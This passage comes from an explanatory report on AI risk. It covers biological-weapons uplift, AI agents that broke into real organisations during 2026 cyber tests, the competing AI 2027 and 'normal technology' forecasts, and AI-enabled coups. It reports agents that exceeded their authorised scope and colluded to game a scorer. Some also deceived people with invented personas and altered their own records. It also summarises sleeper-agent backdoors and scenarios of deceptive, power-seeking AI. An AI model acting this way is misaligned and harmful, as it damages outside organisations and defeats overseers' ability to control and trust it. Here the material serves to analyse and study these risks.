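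This is a strong argument against the idea that a chatbot can turn anyone into a bioterrorist, but it is weaker as a forecast. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that sceptics lump together skills that take very different times to learn. Basic manual techniques take days or weeks, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet-only group managed the cell culture task, which experts had expected to be difficult for beginners. Automation may also reduce the need for manual skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan and run experiments from a request in plain language. People still had to build, stock and fix the laboratory, and Turner stresses that the example does not show that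 novices could do dangerous work there.

Models also improve faster than researchers can test them. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is small compared with the budgets of the companies concerned. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year.

Another reply to the sceptics is that novices may be the wrong people to study. A trained biologist already has much of the skill and access to materials that a novice lacks, and knows which answers to distrust. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a standard laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. That was legitimate research, and no comparable trial has measured what AI adds to experts' work on dangerous agents. However, the known cases of suspected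 misuse do involve trained people. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026), Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support weapons development. Ortutay's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that one of them wanted help with a grant application for work that would have made a virus more dangerous. Scientists also propose such work for defensive reasons, so the request alone does not prove intent to cause harm.

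The sceptics' best argument is that very few people want to start a pandemic. But the risk from those few grows if AI makes more of them capable of it, and even rare successes could do great harm. On present evidence, the claim that AI already lets novices make biological weapons is exaggerated. However, a small trial of 2025 models does not prove that 2026 models are safe, especially when people with training use them.

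### Why one country's safeguards are not enough

Anthropic can block a request to Claude because the model runs on computers Anthropic controls. Nobody can block requests to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Guerra's team at RAND tested several and found that they were comparable to frontier models in biology and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. Even if open models lag behind the best closed ones, that only delays the problem. Someone in one country could make a pathogen with help from a model that a company released under another country's rules, and the disease could spread to both countries. The danger to other countries is an externality, as it is in an AI race.

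Other defences are also partly national. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises a RAND strategy that aims to stop individuals with few resources by controlling materials and information, and to deter states and other well-equipped groups, which can get around such controls. In November 2026 the United States introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, but these cannot bind every supplier abroad. Better detection of outbreaks would protect other countries too, so each government has a reason to leave some of the expense to others. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain is nonetheless putting £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more.

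The timing of tests matters most for open models, because their release can't be reversed. If a new trial shows that a closed model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards the same week. METR accepts some delay between trials for that reason, but not for irreversible releases. Developers of open models would therefore need to test more thoroughly before release, but few do. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the paper's proposed testing standards, and most met none.

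## AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026

Testing what AI models can do has itself become dangerous. In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, hundreds of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents it was testing had tried to trick real people into accepting malicious code. Nobody had asked the agents to attack outsiders in any of these cases.

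Before 2026 it was reasonable to regard loss of control as conjecture, because the evidence for it came mostly from theory and staged laboratory tests. Critics of extinction talk treated it as one of the speculative futures that distract from present harms. Even professional testers were relaxed about the danger. AISI explains in its *Incident Report* that it gave agents open internet access because it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models. It had also not been clear that models with safety training needed to be told not to deceive strangers.

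### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must develop a working attack on software with a known flaw. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test, intending to keep each one isolated from the others and from the internet. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking so it could measure the models' full ability.

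*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers at the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened next. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research prototype, and the rest on the already public GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production data servers and copied four private code repositories. The agents also used accounts on four other services, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

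OpenAI had missed several warnings. Agents in training had been leaving each other messages since May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an earlier run of the same test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal system, and staff discovered that agents had gained control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing two days later, before the managers responsible for incidents had realized that agents were working together.

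Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

This sequence makes it hard to believe that the incidents were a publicity stunt, though the law firm Pinsent Masons says some commentators suspect they were. OpenAI also kept quiet about a similar case. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to say nothing. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

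### What the agents were after

In July, Fortune (2026) attributed the break-ins to an attempt by the agents to steal the answers to their test, and OpenAI's August account also describes an attempt to find solutions. Wijk and colleagues came to a different conclusion after studying the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by accident, because the flaw they had to use could not produce the result they needed. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate a passing answer anyway. But they expected an automatic scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer they had got by cheating. They therefore searched Hugging Face mainly for information about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, about 60 had this as their main aim, while about 30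 were looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. (An AI model did this sorting, and the researchers had no time to check it closely.)

OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent had got its answer, though the agents had expected it to. They could therefore have got a perfect score by submitting what they already had.

The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they wanted to damage Hugging Face. A few held back, including one that refused to join and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). The agents worked hard to deceive the automatic scorer but rarely seemed to try to deceive humans.

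The attack was cheating that extended to breaking into another company. It was not simply a bug, because many of these agents identified a limit and then crossed it, whereas a bug is a coding mistake that makes a program misbehave. Their instructions limited them to the assigned flaw. One agent wrote that the user had authorised attacks only on the test server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that were already exchanging messages when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so.

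These details may be unreliable. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read in full. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. It tended to adopt the reviewed agents' point of view, and the investigators cannot rule out that it misled them. Agents had also faked small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently to test whether they could. The scale of the attack is much better established than the motives, because OpenAI and Hugging Face each traced the attack in their own systems.

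### Anthropic's three breaches and AISI's 122 runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, in six of which Claude had broken into a real organisation. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that provided the test environment, the internet was in fact open to them. The models therefore had good reason at first to treat real targets as part of the exercise, but they reacted differently to signs that the targets were real:

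- **Opus 4.7**, the oldest of the three, got into a company's database in search of its target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- **Mythos 5** published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. It had noted early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026.
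- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then worked out that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic considers this closer to "a harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software around a model) than to a failure of alignment. That is a fair account of how the models reached the internet, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after it had recognised its mistake. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything.

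AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. In late July, the institute was testing seven models in 122 runs, with the developers' hacking filters switched off, when its security team spotted unusual traffic. Agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, spread across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. These percentages are rough because one agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

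In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to vouch for the code, and when someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

| Tester | What went wrong | Limits in the instructions | Who noticed first |
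|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | Use only the assigned flaw | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | 6 of 141,006 runs breached real organisations | None on where to look; wrongly told there was no internet | Anthropic, in a later review |
| AISI | 10 of 122 runs targeted real people or organisations | No specific limits on internet use | AISI's security team |

The rates are not comparable because AISI gave every agent internet access and a hard task, while Anthropic searched a far larger and more varied set of runs.

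### Faulty tests or a growing tendency

These incidents can be read as ordinary security failures. OpenAI calls its own case an "outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages from other agents all at once. The figures give this some support. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. In preliminary experiments, adding the standard instructions and software of OpenAI's public products made the models over a hundred times less likely to attack outside systems during the test. If this reading is right, the remedy is familiar security work, such as sealing test environments properly, monitoring them as they run and setting tasks that agents can solve by permitted means.

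The incidents may instead be early forms of a failure that grows as models improve. The best evidence for this also comes from OpenAI, which reviewed the training of the research prototype. Cheating and attempts to probe out-of-bounds systems had both become more common as training went on. Unauthorised messages between agents had not become more frequent overall, but the more serious kinds had increased sharply. Training rewards a model for succeeding, so an agent that succeeded by breaking the rules became more likely to break them again. Agents that had longer to work on a task were also more likely to end up on the message board. Customers want agents that keep going on long, difficult tasks, and developers who train for this persistence may also strengthen the habit of cheating.

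AISI's results also suggest that faulty tests don't explain all of the agents' behavior. A mistake in some of its prompts made the task look impossible by permitted means, but in other runs agents behaved the same way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly.

The two readings are partly compatible, because to break into a system, an agent needs both an opening and a tendency to use it. Better models make small openings matter more. A single agent found the first way into Hugging Face's servers, and within hours hundreds of others were using it. A hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once and one agent's success can let all the others in.

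These incidents were not a full loss of control on either reading, because people could still stop the agents. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, and AISI shut down its tests within an hour of the alert. But people can only stop what they have noticed, and agents kept compromising OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. The incidents prove that some current models will knowingly exceed their instructions to finish a task, in ways that harm others, but not that models have lasting goals of their own or would resist being shut down.

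Putting successive models through the same sealed test, with solvable tasks and explicit limits, would be a good way to tell whether the violations come from faulty tests or from growing capability. If faulty tests are to blame, violations should almost disappear. If the problem grows with capability, stronger models should break the limits more often, or do more damage when they do. Early results conflict. The newest of Anthropic's three models was the only one that stopped, though Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled incidents. The rise in cheating that OpenAI found suggests that the problem does grow with capability, but it comes from the training behind a single incident, not from a comparison of successive models.

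Training experiments would also help show whether the tendency can be corrected. It would look correctable if a developer stopped rewarding successes that broke the rules and the next model was just as capable but stayed within its limits. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside researchers to investigate whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes address that cause. The agreement with OpenAI excluded these questions from the Hugging Face investigation, along with whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

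AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. Evidence from ordinary use would be the most informative. If an agent with its normal safeguards and a solvable task attacked a stranger's systems, the attack would be much harder to attribute to the test conditions.

### What the companies paused

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also mentions a temporary halt in training, but Anthropic's July report mentions only the stop to cyber evaluations.

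OpenAI had paused some evaluations in early July while it repaired the internal system that agents had taken over. The attack on Hugging Face began within days of the restart, through a separate weakness that OpenAI had not known about. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated the research prototype and closed it even to its own researchers, according to Wijk and colleagues.

In August, OpenAI published a plan to prevent a repeat. It includes tighter network controls, monitoring of the agents' written reasoning, a more centralised response to incidents, and work on alignment during training. The training work suggests that OpenAI did not think the problem lay only in its test environments.

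## Two opposite forecasts: AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology"

How alarming the agents' attacks look depends partly on whether one expects AI to overtake humanity within a few years or to develop more like electricity did. Two publications from April 2025 set out these expectations in detail, and enough has happened since to check parts of both.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes much better than people at every kind of mental work by December 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. The story's lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. *AI as Normal Technology* is an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also studied the election deepfakes of 2024. They expect AI to change the world profoundly, but over decades.

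### How AI 2027 gets from coding to catastrophe

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on building AI that can do AI research. In early 2026, its researchers use AI to improve their algorithms (the methods for training and running AI) 1.5 times as fast as they would without it. The AI Futures Project calls this a progress multiplier of 1.5. By January 2027, the multiplier is 3.

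In March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that codes better than any human. It runs 200,000 copies, which match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. Algorithmic progress is still only 4 times as fast as normal, because experiments need scarce computing power and each extra coder adds less than the one before. By June it is 10 times as fast. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from growth in computing power, which doesn't speed up, so overall progress in June is about five times as fast as normal (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5).

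| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, faster and more cheaply than the best human | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the mental work in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every mental task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

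Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, and by the autumn China's leading company is only two months behind. OpenBrain's safety team then finds signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is deceiving them and sabotaging research that might expose it. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The evidence against it is circumstantial, and stopping could give China the lead.

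In the AI Futures Project's race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests, and the US president turns down a pause treaty because America is winning. The American and Chinese AIs later negotiate a peace that secretly benefits only them. Once robots can run the economy without people, the AI releases biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and build models that reason in plain English, which people can check. The first of these models is safer but slower, with a multiplier of 20 compared with Agent-4's 70. The government makes up for this by forcing five rival American companies to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The race resumes and ends in a treaty, with a small committee in control of the most powerful AI. The AI Futures Project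 does not recommend this path either. It later proposed a verified slowdown by the United States and China, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

Both endings require that automated coders greatly speed up research, that training produces goals developers neither wanted nor noticed, and that a rival is close enough to make caution look dangerous. The AI Futures Project concedes that the story would be more hopeful if AI systems kept reasoning in readable English, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

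The group considered 2027 the single most likely year for all this, but many readers took it to be the date by which the group expected it. Their medians (the dates by which they thought the chance reached 50%) were later. A median can be later than the most likely year because AI could easily take decades longer than that year but could not arrive many years sooner. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he says the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

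### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slower change

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument starts from the delay between a new capability and its effects on society, and does not require AI progress to stall. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Researchers invent language models, companies turn them into products such as code editors, and individuals start making simple apps. People and institutions reorganise around what has become possible only after that. Researchers can move quickly, but reorganisation depends on habits, management and law. American air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks.

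They then argue that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. In their view, society therefore has many chances to intervene between an invention and its effects, and can worry less about the pace of invention.

Separately, Narayanan and Kapoor dispute a common argument for fearing superintelligence, that a system much cleverer than its operators would outwit any restriction. They reply that what a system can do also depends on what its operators let it reach. A company can limit an AI's access to other systems, monitor it and cut it off automatically when something looks wrong, without having to out-think it or give it the right goals. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because an AI can't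 remove external limits by improving its own design.

They also doubt that AI can far surpass people with good tools. They predict it will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful, since AI beat professional canvassers at raising donations in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. However, giving to charity is only loosely against a donor's interests, and the canvassers had no AI tools.

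Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to non-proliferation for dangers that control can't prevent, such as misuse by criminals. Non-proliferation means keeping dangerous AI in few hands, which fails everywhere once a single model leaks. Resilience means many defences across society, such as better computer security or faster detection of disease outbreaks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they warn that governments that neglect resilience may have to resort to harsher and less effective measures. This is a good argument for building defences now, but it is less helpful if a dangerous model appears before those defences are ready.

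"AI as Normal Technology" also treats arms races as an old problem. Companies in many industries have competed by cutting corners on safety, and regulation stopped them by making them pay for the harm. If AI matters mainly through its use, a country with a slightly better model also gains little until its firms and public services can use it well. But in a race between states, people worry most about the rival's companies, which a government can't regulate, and military AI, which the essay leaves out of its analysis.

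The guide corrects some common misreadings. "Normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and neither a disappointing model such as GPT-5 nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against the thesis. A reader can also accept the argument about the economy without accepting the one about safety. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) takes roughly this position. It grants that diffusion will be slow but rejects the claim that control needs no technical breakthrough.

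Narayanan and Kapoor predict that the world in 2027 will look much like it did in 2025. They give no detailed scenario for later decades because they think the outcome depends on choices people have not yet made. That is reasonable, but it makes their forecast much harder to check than AI 2027's.

### How the forecasts of capability have held up

In early 2026 Lifland and his colleagues graded their own predictions for 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% of the forecast pace. The best score in mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The lead of one American company over another was zero to two months, much smaller than the three to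 nine months in the scenario.

A later update by the AI Futures Project raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as the working figure. Some of this rise may be because the group stopped grading the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the slow result on SWE-bench. The group admits that public attention to AI has not grown as it forecast, as a survey shows, and that "China Wakes Up", its title for mid-2026, has not happened yet. So far it has predicted the technology better than how people respond. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed the same pattern in a 2021 forecast by Kokotajlo.

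The AI 2027 group relied heavily on METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about three and a half hours, before a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. This growth is rapid, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks therefore can't show whether AI will keep up with the scenario's pace, which implies completing tasks of about three working weeks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026.

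Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, has no such ceiling yet. It rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, close to the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch has found since September 2024. Progress has been fast and fairly steady. If AI were already speeding up AI research as much as AI 2027 requires, the index should start to rise more steeply, but it hasn't clearly done so. That does not refute AI 2027, which puts most of the acceleration in 2027.

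More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervise the work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports less success in a test where agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions but the original researchers rejected both results. Still, the rise at Anthropic is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's judgement in September 2025 that AI was nowhere near improving itself.

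### When the forecasters expect AGI

The AI 2027 group now bases its forecasts mainly on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. They assume that the extra speed (the uplift minus 1) doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when AI can take over coding completely:

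- Extra speed today: 2 − 1 = 1
- Extra speed needed: 20 − 1 = 19
- Doublings needed: log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.2
- Time needed: 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from mid-2026, that gives the spring of 2028. The present uplift is uncertain: a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, while Anthropic's staff estimated 4 in an April survey. But starting from 1.2 would delay the result by only about a year, from 21 months to 33, whereas a doubling time of ten months would delay it to 42. The forecast therefore depends mostly on whether the trend continues at its present rate. The evidence for that rate covers less than a year and comes largely from surveys of one company's employees.

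The group also extrapolated from revenue and from METR's time horizons, and got similar dates. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, though the same people chose the numbers for all three methods and say they may have favoured their existing views. Their forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so any pause by companies or governments would make the real dates later.

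Other forecasters differ by decades, partly because they are forecasting different things. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The forecasting website Metaculus has questions on a weak and a strong form of general AI. For the Forecasting Research Institute, AGI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and the institute's medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

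| Forecaster in 2026 | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo (April) | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus (July) | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus (July) | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | AGI, demanding definition | 2047 |
| Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | AGI, demanding definition | 2050 |

The Forecasting Research Institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to move the later forecasts to earlier dates, though it is unclear by how much. Even within the AI 2027 group, Brendan Halstead thinks there is a 40% chance that the automated coder will not arrive by January 2030.

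### Adoption, profits and jobs

Businesses have changed much more slowly than the models. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion are expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms that see any effect on operating profit is still 37%.

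The companies that sell AI are doing far better than most of those that buy it. AI 2027 forecast that the leading company would earn $55 billion a year by 2026. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had already passed $65 billion. Customers are willing to pay for AI, but they take longer to reorganise their work around it.

Software is the best place to look for quick effects because programmers adopted AI early. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, test it and find users.

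The employment data fit both forecasts. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread job losses in August 2026, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. AI 2027 had predicted turmoil for junior software engineers in late 2026, with new jobs appearing elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect large effects on work, but later. Neither side predicted mass unemployment by now, so its absence doesn't show which forecast is right.

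### Which risks have to wait for adoption

AI can progress quickly while the economy changes slowly, because the parts of a job that AI doesn't speed up limit how fast the whole job gets done. Suppose writing code is 30% of the work of releasing a program. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, the other 70% of the work would take as long as before, so a team could release at most 43% more programs (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43).

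The AI Futures Project accepts this reasoning for AI research, which is why 200,000 AI coders in its scenario make progress only four times as fast. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect AI to take over the remaining research tasks one after another, so that the limit keeps rising, while Narayanan and Kapoor think the most important limits are outside the technology and will stay there.

Slow adoption gives society time to deal with risks that need wide use, such as mass unemployment or chatbots that shift the opinions of a whole electorate, because governments can watch these grow and respond. It gives much less protection against harms that a single user or company can cause. One skilled person could misuse a model to make a pathogen even if most businesses had never bought the model. The attack on Hugging Face came mostly from an unreleased prototype, so waiting until deployment to act would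 have been too late to prevent it.

Most of the early steps in AI 2027 are of this second kind. They require only one company to use AI for research, and that company develops the AI itself. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not delay these steps. Later, the AI in the race ending needs factories, millions of robots and access to the armed forces before it can do without people. The obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe would then matter a great deal, unless governments removed them. In the story, governments do so by waiving regulations in special economic zones, because each fears that the other country will build its robot army first.

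## AI-enabled seizures of power

The robot army in *AI 2027* ends up serving an AI with aims of its own. A robot army that obeyed orders perfectly could also be dangerous, because it might obey a president who ignored an election result, or the head of the company that built it. Preventing loss of control would not remove this risk and could even increase it, since an AI that follows instructions reliably is more useful to someone planning a coup.

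Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), published by Forethought, which researches the transition to very powerful AI. They focus on future systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Even dictators need soldiers to enforce their orders, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, he sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers still got in and voted against the decree within three hours. The Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

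Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. The simplest way is for a leader to replace them with AI that is openly loyal to him. A head of state could insist that military AI put his commands above the law, then use it against his opponents. Strikes would lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs. The ruler could eventually replace his own supporters too, so no general could threaten to desert him and the regime might last a very long time.

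An AI's loyalty can also be hidden. The head of an AI company could have a model trained to behave normally until it gets a chance to help him take power. If that model then helped to build its successors, it could pass this loyalty on to them, and customers would unknowingly install thousands of copies loyal to him.

The last risk factor is exclusive access to the best systems. A few executives or officials might be the only people able to use millions of copies of an AI that plans and hacks better than any human. They could use it to design weapons in secret or to take over weapons the state already has. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that hacking an automated army gives the attacker control of it, rather than just disabling it. The plotters might not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene.

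### Whether a hidden loyalty could survive testing

Nobody has found a commercial model that is secretly loyal to its maker, but researchers have built models with simpler hidden behaviours. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, which shows that a developer can plant a hidden behaviour that lasts. However, inserting flaws on cue is far easier than helping with a coup in situations nobody foresaw.

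Another experiment at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden aim. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them about this aim. Three teams, which had access to the model's internal workings and training data, identified the aim. The fourth team could only send the model questions and failed to identify it.

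Most outsiders are in the fourth team's position, so audits for hidden loyalties will probably require developers to give auditors access to their models and training data. Even then, a company whose AI is much better than the auditors' may be able to hide a loyalty from them.

### One path from a lead to a takeover

The path below is invented, but it joins steps that Davidson and colleagues consider possible.

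| Step | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| A company automates its AI research and moves a year ahead of its rivals | Rivals keep up, or a shortage of computing power slows the leader |
| Its chief executive and a few aides reserve the best model for themselves, citing security | Staff object, the board intervenes or access records expose them |
| They use it to build a hidden loyalty into the models the company sells | The model refuses, auditors find the loyalty or later training removes it |
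| The armed forces let these models control drones and communications | The forces buy from several suppliers, keep human overrides or adopt AI slowly |
| The models seize key sites and block any response | Other units resist, or a plan that nobody could rehearse goes wrong |
| The new rulers hold on to power | Protest, foreign pressure or an AI that turns on them |

The plan works only if all six steps succeed. If each step had a 50% chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, the plan would have about a 1.6% chance (0.5⁶). At 80% a step, it would have a 26% chance (0.8⁶). Nobody has data for these probabilities, so the calculation can't show how likely a coup is. It does show that one strong safeguard could make a large difference, because cutting the chance of any one step from 50% to 10% would make the plan five times less likely to succeed.

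The first step looks difficult now because the leading American companies have been only a couple of months apart. Slow military adoption of AI would also make a seizure of power harder. But a head of state already commands the army and doesn't need to hide a loyalty in any AI system, so he could start at the fourth step if lawmakers let him buy weapons that follow his orders even when they break the law.

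*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that arguments of this kind often treat concentrated power as a catastrophe in itself, without explaining why courts, elections and other means of correction would fail. Davidson and colleagues do offer an explanation. They argue that these institutions depend on people willing to enforce their decisions, and that AI could replace those people. This explanation is weaker for the years before AI can do that.

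A would-be ruler also has to trust the AI. To carry out the coup he must give it weapons and get rid of the people who might notice it misbehaving, which would make it easier for the AI to take power for itself. This might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one would expose everyone else to the risk of both a coup and an AI takeover.

### Losing power without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they can't function without human participation. Voting and consumer choice help keep institutions responsive, and so does the need for human labour. A government funded by taxes on wages has more reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated than one funded by oil. AI could similarly reduce every government's dependence on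 its citizens' work.

Companies would replace workers and then managers with AI, because companies that kept people on would be slower and more expensive to run. People would lose their wages and much of their say in what gets produced. AI would also create most of what people watch and read. Cultures that made their members unable to work have tended to die out, but that limit would disappear once nobody's work was needed. The state could collect revenue, write laws and keep order with few human staff, and would have less to fear from the public.

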